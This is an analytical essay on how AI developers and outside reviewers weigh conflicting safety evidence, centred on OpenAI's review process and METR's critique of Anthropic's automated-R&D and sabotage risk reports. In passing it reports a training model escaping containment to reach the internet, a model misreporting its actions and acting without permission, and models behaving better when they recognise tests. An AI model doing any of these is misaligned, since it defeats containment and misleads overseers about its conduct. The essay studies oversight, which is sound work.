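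A veto is also useful only if people feel free to use it. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026 and argued that specific rules and new laws would not be enough without a change of culture. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi agrees and adds that determined people can game any rule.

The guidelines are stricter about new doubts than DeepMind was in its scheming case, where it listed defeaters but still expected the case to hold. OpenAI plans to be ready to pause every affected run immediately if someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

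### From training to release

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that reviewers consider whether the protections together are sufficient for what the model can do and access. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it is less certain of the model's alignment. Once a model is in use and has wider access, alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more.

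The same red-team result can therefore deserve different weight at different stages. A model that sometimes tries to exceed its instructions may be an acceptable risk inside a sealed environment but not on an employee's computer. Reviewers also need to know how easy the model is to monitor, for example whether it states an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. OpenAI tests containment by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet. It writes only that its senior committees "may" review and oversee these decisions.

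On September 20, an OpenAI model in training exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. OpenAI had little to weigh, because one confirmed escape disproves the claim that the containment works, even if many earlier attempts had failed.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was less honest about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission. The decision is consistent with the worst-result rule, but commercial reasons also favoured it. According to thezvi, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described it as part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. The cancellation is therefore weak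 evidence of what OpenAI would do with equally bad results from a model that customers wanted.

### What outside assessors can see

In November, OpenAI signed agreements for four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) to assess its alignment work and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they may receive, including model checkpoints, source code, training data and discussions with researchers. OpenAI describes the assessments as "complementing our safety cases".

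Apollo's task is relevant to conflicting evidence because its conclusion depends on several kinds of evidence at once. As thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, explains, a team of six will spend four months testing four claims about subversion, meaning that a model covertly works against its developers:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests and red teaming do not bring it out.
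3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

These claims can fail separately. If red-teamers find no subversion but the training records show that the model earned rewards for it, Apollo has reason to doubt the red team's result. If the monitors miss hidden reasoning, a clean record of internal use also becomes weaker evidence, because the same monitors may have missed real attempts at subversion.

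However, the assessors have limited access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of them can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before talking substantively with an employee the company hasn't already approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, argues that employees are the people who can show assessors what they have missed. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

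Apollo also can't publish information from employee discussions unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal or refusal limits its conclusions. Readers could then learn that relevant evidence exists but couldn't judge whether it would have changed the result.

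### Duties to disclose and duties to explain

AI laws mostly require a company to publish its test results and justify its overall decision, rather than explain how it weighed conflicting results.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has been in force since January 1, 2026. According to TensorFeed, it covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and places the heaviest duties on developers whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. Those developers have to publish a framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they also have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Under these duties, a developer could report a high benchmark score, an unsuccessful red team and a divided expert panel without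 explaining how much weight it gave to each.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI goes further. Companies that sign its safety chapter must report to the EU's AI Office on each covered model and justify why the model's risks are acceptable. The Code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with duties under the EU AI Act that have applied since August 2025. In the framework it wrote to meet the Code, OpenAI commits to documenting this justification and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". For the invented uplift case, one such condition might be a new trial in which novices succeed.

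The Code requires a company to explain its decision, and a good explanation would probably have to address any serious conflict in the evidence. But the Code doesn't expressly require the company to compare benchmarks, red teaming and expert judgement, or to explain why it discounted one of them. The report goes to the regulator, so the public may not see the full reasoning.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like California's law, it relies mainly on published safety frameworks and disclosure. Unlike the US disability rule, which names supportability and consistency, neither state's law names factors that a company must discuss when its evidence conflicts.

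In September 2026, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements and supported two California bills on independent assessment, SB 813 on its infrastructure and AB 1405 on standards for AI auditors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports that OpenAI has also argued for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Such definitions would help reviewers reject a badly designed benchmark or a hurried red-team exercise, but would be less useful when the results of a sound benchmark and a sound red-team exercise conflict, as in the invented water-utility case.

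## Writing the justification so that a reviewer can test it

A developer can explain in writing how it weighed conflicting results even where no law requires it. The explanation is useful if a reviewer can follow the reasoning and find the step they disagree with. For that, it should include:

- the exact claim, with the model version, safeguards and users it covers
- the supportability of each source
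- where the sources agree and conflict, and whether any of them relied on another
- the weight of each source, with the reason for it and the date the developer chose it
- dissenting views and the reasons behind them
- the doubt that remains and who accepted it
- the result that would change the weighting

Many safety cases leave some of this out. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that authors often claim a system is no worse than a baseline without setting a threshold or saying whether anyone had assessed the baseline. Many also don't state how independent, recent or reproducible their evidence is. Its proposed templates require all of this, along with the events that would trigger a new review. If a system passes one threshold and fails another, the developer also has to justify which takes priority.

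Lee and colleagues' worked example shows why the claim has to be exact. In it, a pilot AI system replaces one of the two people who evaluate bids for government contracts, and the claim is that the new process is at least as safe, fair and reliable as the old one. In 200 synthetic cases, a person and the AI system gave inconsistent reviews 2.8 percent of the time, compared with 3.0 percent for two people. This supports a claim about consistency but not one about fairness, because two reviewers can agree on an unfair score. Lee and colleagues also set a limit of 5 percent for the difference between the processes, but they give that difference as −0.2 percent in one passage and 2.8 percent in another. A 5-point limit would allow the new process to be inconsistent 8 percent of the time, well over twice the human rate.

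### A specimen for the novice-uplift case

With a few more invented details, the developer in the uplift case could write:

> We claim that Model M (version 3, safeguards off) does not substantially improve a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. Before testing, we were 70 percent confident of this. We fixed the likelihood ratios below on 1 May, before the first result. The model outscored most biologists on a benchmark of written questions, but a harmless model could do the same, so this is weak evidence against the claim (0.63). Four red-teamers got no dangerous help in three weeks. They had also failed in four of ten attempts on a reference model that does give such help, so their result is moderate evidence for the claim (2.25). Seven of nine biosecurity experts were worried, which is moderate evidence against it (0.43). The benchmark and the panel therefore conflict with the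 red team. We did not record which experts had seen the benchmark score. The chance that the claim is false is 41 percent if none had and 27 percent if all had. Two experts dissented because they think novices mainly lack laboratory skill. We will remove the safeguards only if the chance that the claim is false is below 1 percent, because we consider releasing a dangerous model about 100 times as bad as restricting a harmless one. The safeguards therefore stay on. Someone may still get around them, and our head of safety accepted that risk on 20 June. If a new panel that had not seen the score was not worried, the chance would fall to 11 percent, which would change our weighting but not our decision. A large laboratory trial could change both.

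A reviewer can redo this calculation and challenge any figure in it. They can also work out that reducing the chance from 41 percent to 1 percent would take further evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 70. A trial as small as the 2025 laboratory trial with novices would provide far less. That trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success, so if real uplift meant a doubling, finding no effect would have a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. The reviewer might therefore ask how large a trial the developer has in mind.

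The specimen gives the chance that the claim is false, as Barrett and colleagues advise. They warn that people may take more risk when told that something has a 90 percent chance of going well than when told that it has a 10 percent chance of going badly.

Compare a vague version of the same justification:

> We tested the model extensively with leading benchmarks and expert red teaming, and consulted biosecurity specialists. After giving appropriate weight to all the evidence, we are confident the model does not pose a significant risk of novice uplift. We will continue to monitor the situation.

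| Wording | What a reviewer cannot check |
|---|---|
| "the model" | Which version the developer tested, and with which safeguards |
| "leading benchmarks" | What the scores were and whether they count against the claim |
| "expert red teaming" | How long it lasted and how often the team misses a real capability |
| "consultation" | What the specialists concluded and what they had already read |
| "appropriate weight" | Which result prevailed, and why |
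| "confident", "significant" | How much doubt remains and how much the developer would accept |
| "continue to monitor" | What finding would reopen the decision |

A justification can be stock wording even if every statement it makes about the testing is true. One sign is that the developer could publish the same paragraph if the results were reversed, with a successful red team and an expert panel that wasn't worried.

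### Tracing claims to their evidence

System cards contain much more detail than that paragraph, but a reader may still struggle to connect the details to a conclusion. In *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models*, Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues tried to make these connections for OpenAI's 2025 GPT-5 card. They extracted 74 claims and worked out 22 safety requirements that the claims seemed to address. They drew justification diagrams, which link a conclusion to a strategy for supporting it and the strategy to its evidence. The diagram for the requirement that GPT-5 be fair has one strategy, benchmarking for bias, and one piece of evidence, the result of a single benchmark.

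The diagrams also show differences that are hard to see in the card, where OpenAI discusses biological and chemical capabilities under one heading. Of the 74 claims, 29 relate to these capabilities. The chemical branch relies on one threshold assessment and the safeguards, while the biological branch has three further strategies. Half of the evidence for the two branches is about safeguards, so a flaw in the safeguards would weaken both.

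Khuu and colleagues inferred the requirements themselves, and they note that checking them would take interviews with the card's authors. They also studied only one card in this depth. The diagrams have a more basic limitation when evidence conflicts, because none of their three elements represents a result that counts against the conclusion. A developer who uses them needs to record defeaters separately.

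### Recording and answering doubts

Defeater Cards are a standard form for recording a doubt about a safety case. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, derived 16 documentation criteria from 46 papers and turned them into a card with basic details and six questions. A card for the main doubt in the specimen might read:

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Details | Doubt U-03, version 1, 20 June. Status: open |
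| What? | The panel's worry may repeat the benchmark result |
| Why? | The 41 percent figure assumes that the panel was independent. If all nine experts had read the score, the figure is 27 percent |
| Who? | An outside reviewer who specialises in expert surveys |
| When? | The panel met four days after the developer circulated the score |
| Where? | The doubt affects the panel's ratio, but not the other two |
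| How? | Ask each expert what they had read. Some may misremember, so doubt will remain |

The form can help a reader notice that an answer doesn't fully address a doubt. One example card concerns a drone that combines radar, optical and other sensors to avoid obstacles. The safety case assumes that several sensors are more reliable than one, but poor calibration can make them share errors. The card lists radar clutter among the causes of the problem. The proposed fix only keeps the optical sensor from pointing too close to the sun, so it can't deal with the clutter, and the card correctly leaves the doubt open.

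Gohar and colleagues demonstrate the cards on the drone and a molecular program, but they haven't yet tested whether cards help reviewers find more errors. They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer records minor doubts and omits or misclassifies serious ones. They suggest outside assessment and automatic searches of logs and past failures as possible remedies.

A developer has to investigate each doubt it records. Under the method that Barrett and colleagues use, a doubt needs no further attention if the developer refutes it with evidence. If the doubt turns out to be right, the developer has to change the system or the argument. Until the developer has done one or the other, the claim in question is unsupported, and so is every broader claim that depends on it. The developer can accept a doubt as residual only if it is minor.

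A doubt about one argument can remain unresolved even when the case as a whole mitigates it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* describes one such doubt about the inability argument, that an AI may use strategies no human would, in which case comparing it with people would understate the risk. A reviewer should check that the case's controls would be enough without the inability argument.

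Someone also has to take responsibility for any doubt that remains. Feakins and colleagues describe how, in traditional safety engineering, the developer documents everything it did to address the risk, and a "risk owner" then accepts the risk or spends more on reducing it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers consider estimating the residual risk before they read the developer's estimate, so that the developer's figure doesn't influence theirs.

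Some residual risks are very hard to estimate. Barrett and colleagues consider a developer that expects to detect new kinds of cyberattack, but perhaps not within the one day its safety case allows. To accept this doubt, the developer has to estimate how much harm an attack could do before anyone notices it, but nobody knows what a new kind of attack will look like. Barrett and colleagues suggest arguing instead that the affected systems could withstand or recover from such an attack, though they don't develop the argument.

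### Choosing which doubts to resolve first

Barrett and colleagues start with doubts about the logic of the argument, because better evidence can't rescue an invalid inference. Next come doubts that would force the largest changes to the system or the argument, since those changes could make other work obsolete. They rank the rest with a score:

(probability + impact) / effort

Probability is the chance that the doubt is right, and impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the developer refuted the doubt. The developer estimates the effort of investigating the doubt on a scale from 0 to 1, and can give any of the three terms extra weight. The score is the sum of probability and impact, divided by effort. With hypothetical values, the doubt that monitoring would miss new attacks scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38. The doubt that executives would follow the shutdown procedure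 scores (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the developer would investigate the monitoring first.

Adding probability to impact is a weakness in this formula. A doubt that is 90 percent likely to be right but has no impact would score 1.5 at an effort of 0.6, higher than both doubts in the illustration. Multiplying probability by impact would give it zero. Barrett and colleagues notice that the impact values are much smaller than the probabilities, and they advise developers to test how the choice of weights affects the ranking.

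In the uplift case, the developer should first find out what the experts had read. The answer could change the result by 14 percentage points, and getting it takes nine emails. Raising the red team's miss rate from 40 to 60 percent would change the result by about 10 points, but measuring that rate more precisely would take many more attempts on the reference model.

### Signs of a poor justification

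A precise justification can still mislead if the developer chose its weights after seeing the results, because it could have picked ones that give the answer it wants. One sign of this is that there is no dated record of the weights. Another is a double standard, such as discounting the panel because it had only nine members but accepting the four-member red team without comment. Lee and colleagues recommend declaring in advance how the results will be combined. If the developer later has a good reason to change the weights, such as discovering that the model cheated on a test, it should publish the answer under both the old and new weights.

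Omitting adverse sources can change the answer even more. In the uplift case, a developer that reported only the red team's result would put the chance that the claim is false at 16 percent instead of 41 percent. A reviewer should be suspicious if every source supports the conclusion, and can ask for a list of every test the developer started, including any it abandoned.

Double counting is likely when experts cite the benchmark score as a reason for their view, or when nobody recorded what the experts had read. The developer can prevent this by collecting the experts' written judgements before showing them any results.

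The checklist by Barrett and colleagues includes two faults that a reviewer can miss when checking each result separately. An argument is circular if it claims that a model lacks an ability and cites a test whose designers assumed that AI systems lack that ability. An argument can also use "uplift" in a stricter sense in its main claim than in its supporting claims, so that the evidence supports a different claim.

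### Justifying a weight when evidence is confidential

Developers have good reason to withhold some evidence, since publishing the questions in a weapons benchmark could help someone build a weapon. Anthropic has published redacted risk reports. But secrecy prevents readers from checking a favourable result, and developers sometimes withhold more than they need to. Khuu and colleagues found that OpenAI's card mentions "12 independent PhD experts" without naming them or explaining why they are unnamed. A developer can protect experts' privacy and still describe their qualifications, their employers' interests and what they had read.

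A developer can safely publish much of what a reader needs to judge a confidential benchmark, including how many questions it has, who wrote them, how human experts scored and how models with known capabilities performed. For a red team, it can publish the time spent, the tools available and the success rate on a reference model.

An independent reviewer can examine confidential evidence and publish a conclusion. Barrett and colleagues offer a model for this in their "sentencing statement", in which an evaluator judges whether the system satisfies the claim. The evaluator also confirms that they understand the system, have looked for doubts and have identified what evidence could disprove the claim. If the evidence is confidential, the evaluator should also state what they saw, what the developer refused to show them and who paid for the review.

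The developer can also publish the calculation with and without the confidential result. If the red team's records are secret, readers of the uplift case would learn that the claim has a 41 percent chance of being false when the red team's result is included and a 61 percent chance when it is left out. They could then decide whether they trust the developer enough to accept a 20-point reduction that they can't check.

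## How reviewers disputed Anthropic's use of a staff survey

In February 2026, Anthropic had to weigh test scores against the judgement of its own staff when assessing whether Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, could automate research and development. The benchmark results were no longer reassuring, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It published enough of its reasoning for METR, an outside reviewer, to dispute it. METR thought the survey was too weak for that purpose, although it agreed that the risk was very low.

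### The argument for very low risk

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers four kinds of catastrophic risk. One is that, by automating research, AI could speed up technical progress enough to upset the balance of power within or between countries, or could develop dangerous goals while doing most of the research itself. Anthropic claims that Opus 4.6 cannot fully automate research in key domains such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI, and is not very close to doing so. It treats AI research as an early proxy for the other domains because it understands that field best. It therefore concludes that the risk of a catastrophe is very low.

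To support the claim, Anthropic asked whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model that can't do a junior researcher's job can't do everyone's, so a reliable "no" would be enough to rule out full automation. The risk report lists five pieces of evidence, and the system card for Opus 4.6 gives more detail about them:

| Evidence | Result for Opus 4.6 | Role in the argument |
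|---|---|---|
| 45 hard software problems | Solved 21.24 on average, just under the threshold of 22.5 | Minor, because it tests for a lower level of ability |
| First set of AI research tasks | Passed the thresholds on most tasks | No longer useful for ruling out the ability |
| Second set of AI research tasks | Scored 0.613, above the threshold of 0.6 | No longer useful for ruling out the ability |
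| Survey of 16 technical staff | Nobody believed the model met the threshold | Main basis for the conclusion |
| Tracking of the pace of model improvement | Roughly steady for about a year | Supporting, but held with low confidence |

The thresholds on the research tasks are meant for ruling an ability out. A score below the threshold suggests that the model lacks the ability, while a score above it only removes that evidence. The benchmarks therefore didn't show that Opus 4.6 could replace a researcher. The threshold of 0.6 was itself an expert judgement, made by the designer of the tasks.

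One result was more worrying than it appears in the table. In one task, the model sped up low-level code 190-fold with Anthropic's standard scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and 427-fold with an experimental scaffold. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold improvement would take a human expert about 40 hours. It took the result as a sign that current tools, more than the model, may be limiting what the model can do.

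Anthropic explained why it gave the survey more weight than the benchmarks. Replacing a researcher takes reliable work over long periods, which short tasks don't measure, and Anthropic thought that observing the model's effect on real work could be more accurate than any fixed set of tasks. These are good reasons, but Anthropic turned to the survey after the model had reached the benchmark thresholds, and it hadn't decided in advance which survey result would rule the ability out. Anthropic called the case for ruling it out "more tenuous than for any previous model" in the system card. It was more confident in the summary of the risk report, where it described the model as far from fully automating research, but full automation is a higher bar than replacing a junior researcher.

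### What the staff answered

Anthropic asked the 16 employees whether three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools would probably turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their own area. Eleven thought this was unlikely, three thought it was likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. So five of the 16, or 31 percent, gave answers that counted against Anthropic's claim.

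Several of those five had also given inconsistent answers; some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and said that each either had an easier or different threshold in mind or became more pessimistic about the model on reflection. The risk report's account of the survey omits the original split and states that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

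The staff also said the model struggled to manage a week of ambiguous work by itself, to revise its plans when it learned something new, and to judge which tasks mattered most to the company. They estimated that it raised their productivity by 30 to 700 percent, with a median estimate of 100 percent.

Anthropic had previously surveyed its heaviest users. This time it deliberately included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles. Anthropic acknowledges that heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate, while lighter users may not know the model well enough to judge it. It also wrote that it would expect a model at the threshold to get many positive answers across most or all parts of the company. Five positive answers out of 16 might still have fallen short of that loose standard, but it would have been hard to describe the remaining risk as very low.

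### METR's objections to the survey

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* rates each objection by severity. A "significant" issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim but doesn't overturn the report's main conclusion, and a "minor" issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. METR recorded no "critical" issues, which would have made it disagree with the conclusion.

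The survey's coarse answer options were a significant problem. The most reassuring option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people would have chosen it whether they each saw a 45 percent chance or a 1 percent chance. A larger survey with the same options would have had the same fault. METR recommends adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as below 1 percent, or letting people enter any percentage.

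METR also doubts that people can answer such questions accurately, and rates this as significant too. It cites its own trial of experienced programmers, who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down. But if Anthropic's staff overestimated AI's help in the same way, the model would be less capable than they thought, which would strengthen Anthropic's case.

METR especially doubts that people can judge the upper limit of what a model can do when they have hardly used it. This objection is stronger because Anthropic asked staff about future tools they had not tried. The jump from 190-fold to 427-fold shows how much a new scaffold can add on one task. According to the risk report, some of the staff's experience was also with earlier versions of the model. METR recommends that Anthropic describe what access participants had and for how long.

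METR considers the survey's framing a minor issue. Anthropic called the survey "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told participants at the start that it was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model required ASL-4, a stricter level of protection. The most important question was in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thinks this wording could lead employees to understate what the model can do. The employees also had a stake in the answer, because finding that the model had reached the threshold would have created more work for their employer.

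Another minor issue was that Anthropic followed up with only five people. Employees may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, and nobody asked the other 11 whether they had misunderstood the question in the opposite direction. METR saw summaries of the conversations and found no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly. Calling the issue minor still seems lenient, because the follow-up changed the share of worrying answers from 31 percent to zero. Anthropic could have reduced the doubt by asking some of the other 11 the same questions.

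The sample size was also a minor issue. If Anthropic had picked 16 employees at random and all had said no, up to about 17 percent of the whole staff could still have disagreed, at 95 percent confidence. For the original five out of 16, the range is 11 to 59 percent. Surveying more employees would narrow these ranges and give a better estimate of what the staff believe, but the staff could still be wrong.

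### Gaps in the rest of the argument

METR found two significant issues that a better survey wouldn't fix. The first is that AI could greatly speed up progress before it automates research completely. For example, it could write all the code, run every experiment and analyse the results while people chose the research direction. Such a model couldn't fully replace a researcher, but it could still cause the rapid progress that Anthropic is worried about.

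Anthropic's own wording supports this objection. In its recommendations for the industry, Anthropic describes the dangerous capability as one that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. Its argument that the risk is low mostly addresses full automation. Of the evidence in its table, only the tracking of model improvement directly concerns acceleration, and Anthropic describes that work as early-stage.

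The second issue is Anthropic's use of AI research as an early proxy for other fields. METR thinks Anthropic is probably right that AI research would be automated early, but it wants an explicit argument. That argument could rest on comparisons between models and human experts in each field, or on trials that measure how much AI helps those experts. In the terms of Assurance 2.0, the method that DeepMind's reviewers used, Anthropic hadn't justified the inference from its evidence about AI research to a claim about weapons or energy research. METR didn't investigate the matter deeply because it lacks expertise in some of those fields.

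In its summary table, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. But it marked itself "uncertain" about whether a lack of full automation is enough to consider the risk low.

### Why METR still agreed about the risk

METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had only had the risk report. It agreed because its own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 couldn't do research in key domains by itself, and because the public had been using the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field.

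METR's test results are consistent with what the staff said about week-long work. METR estimates the model's 50 percent time horizon at roughly 11 to 12 hours, well short of a working week. The tests are also more independent of the survey than answers from a second group of Anthropic employees would be, because METR's result doesn't depend on how Anthropic worded its questions.

The lack of public reports is weaker evidence, since a company or government that had automated its research might keep quiet about it. It also came too late to support Anthropic's decision to release the model in February, before there had been any public use to learn from. The release may have been the right decision, but Anthropic's written case for it relied on the survey more than the survey could justify. Soon after the release, the blogger thezvi similarly wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic was right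 to release the model but that its process for making such decisions was breaking down.

METR's agreement was also soon out of date, because it covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models. METR notes that it doesn't apply to Claude Mythos Preview.

### The missing answer and Anthropic's reply

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on April 27, 2026. The original covers the risk report as it stood that day. The updated version assumes Anthropic would make two corrections in response.

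The more important correction concerned the survey result, which METR considered inaccurate as published. One of the five employees Anthropic had contacted never directly said that the model fell below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but it had still counted the answer as a "no". Anthropic could accurately have reported that 15 people put the chance below 50 percent after the follow-up and that one didn't directly answer.

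The other correction added the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to scaffolding, but Anthropic left the word out of the risk report, which made the staff's answers sound slightly stronger than they were. Someone who thinks the model would need a major new scaffold to do the job could truthfully answer "unlikely" to the survey question.

Because METR expected Anthropic to make both changes, it removed these two issues from the updated review and raised no objection to how Anthropic had presented its evidence. Its objections to the reasoning stayed the same. In the accompanying post, METR recommends reading the original review, which includes the miscounted answer.

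Anthropic also sent METR information that wasn't in the risk report, including an analysis of how its staff used the model, results from a capabilities index and examples of the model's mistakes. METR found that this evidence suggested lower risk, but METR still needed outside evidence to conclude that the risk was very low.

### METR's reviews of the sabotage reports

METR had been more satisfied with Anthropic's arguments about sabotage. Sabotage here means that a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic described this risk from its deployed models as "very low, but not fully negligible" in its 2025 announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*. METR reviewed the report and agreed with that conclusion.

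Anthropic wrote another sabotage report for Opus 4.6, partly to avoid depending on the difficult judgement of whether the model could replace a researcher. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) again broadly agreed with the conclusion but questioned parts of the reasoning. One concern was that a model that recognises it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, which would make the results of Anthropic's alignment tests less reassuring.

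Anthropic found that Opus 4.6 and the previous model reasoned at similar rates about whether they were being tested, and that this reasoning had a moderate effect on Opus 4.6's behaviour. Anthropic argued that the effect wasn't hiding anything important, because it had also examined the model's internal workings and its behaviour in early real-world use.

The sabotage argument could survive some doubt about the tests because it had other support. As Anthropic set it out in the February risk report, the argument makes four claims:

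1. Anthropic's training methods are unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals.
2. Tests and monitoring found no such goals in Opus 4.6.
3. The model is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from those tests.
4. The model's limited ability to reason secretly and carry out complex plans would make serious sabotage very difficult under Anthropic's safeguards.

Anthropic says no single claim is sufficient. If the model behaved better because it recognised the tests, the second and third claims would be weaker, but experience with earlier models would still support the first. The argument about automated research had much less other support once the benchmarks stopped being useful. Both reports rated the risk as very low, but METR found one conclusion better supported than the other.

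### Anthropic's August 2026 risk report

By its next risk report, in August, Anthropic was less confident about automated research. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post on ai.rud.is, gives the new rating as "low" and says Anthropic held it with noticeably less conviction because its best tests had saturated. The post treats the rating as unchanged, but the overall rating in February was "very low".

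Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic saw signs that its models' ability to do research automatically was accelerating. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), the company believed that AI had significantly sped up its research, but had not yet doubled its speed.

In the July system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic more directly addressed the gap between acceleration and full automation. It judged that the model was not close to substituting for Anthropic's researchers and had not crossed a separate threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. A model could cross that threshold without being able to substitute for researchers, so the two judgements need different evidence.

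### How Claude can lead 26 percent of the work without doubling the pace

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous AI). At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or above, and no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

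The figure describes who does the work, not how much faster the company makes progress. Amdahl's law, a formula from computing, shows why the two can differ. If AI speeds up a share *f* of the work by a factor of *s* and the rest takes as long as before, then:

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

If *f* is 0.26 and the rest of the work goes no faster, the overall speed-up can't exceed 1/0.74, or about 1.35, even if Claude does its share instantly. But AI also helps with much of the other work, so the real speed-up could be larger. Suppose, for example, that the 26 percent goes five times as fast, another 64 percent goes 1.4 times as fast, and the last 10 percent doesn't change. The work as a whole would then go about 1.6 times as fast. Both calculations assume that each share of the work originally took the same share of the time, which Anthropic's index may not measure.

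The slowest steps can also cancel out gains elsewhere. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that people at Anthropic couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, so review became the constraint. Anthropic's engineers were producing eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026. But Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality.

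Staff surveys also call for caution because employees' output can grow faster than research progresses. In February, the median participant thought Opus 4.6 had doubled their productivity. In a March poll of 130 Anthropic employees, the median estimate was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as without AI. Yet in August the company still didn't believe its research was going twice as fast. The employees may have been right about their own output, since producing more code or experiments doesn't advance research at the same rate. They may also have overestimated the benefit, as the programmers in METR's trial did.

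The index gives some support to the February conclusion. If Claude led less than 1 percent of the work at that time, it wasn't close to automating research the way Anthropic was then using it. Work records are also a different kind of evidence from employees' forecasts. But they show only what people asked a model to do, and it might have been capable of more.

The rise to 26 percent in six months makes METR's objection about acceleration more important. A company where AI carried out all the research and people only set the direction could have nearly all of its work at AL4 and none at AL5. Anthropic would be correct that the AI wasn't fully autonomous, but that wouldn't show that the risk was low.

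Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so it may miss work that leaves few records. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI work carries risks. If the AI raters overrate work by models like themselves, the 26 percent figure could be too high.

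### What METR could see and readers could not

Readers of the risk report couldn't have found many of the survey's faults themselves. Anthropic gave METR the list of questions, details of the follow-up, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR could also discuss these with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR found that Anthropic's summaries generally matched this material, apart from the problems it described. But it received only summaries of the follow-up conversations, so it couldn't check how Anthropic had questioned the five employees.

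METR had greater access in some respects for the 2025 pilot. It received unredacted versions of the sabotage report and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, got written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). Anthropic also asked METR whether the redactions in the public version were appropriate. The section on automated research relied heavily on tests and monitoring that the public couldn't see, but it had no specific redactions for METR to judge, and METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to withhold that evidence.

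Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review, because their agreement gave the company a general right to veto publication. The agreement also let Anthropic redact sensitive information, which it didn't do. METR could tell the public throughout that it was reviewing the report, so people might have noticed if no review had appeared. Anthropic allowed a critical review, which is some evidence that it didn't use its power to suppress criticism, but readers still depend on the company to do the same next time. METR wants future agreements to let companies redact information but not veto a whole review. The companies that took part in METR's later industry-wide assessment, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), had no right to approve its publication.

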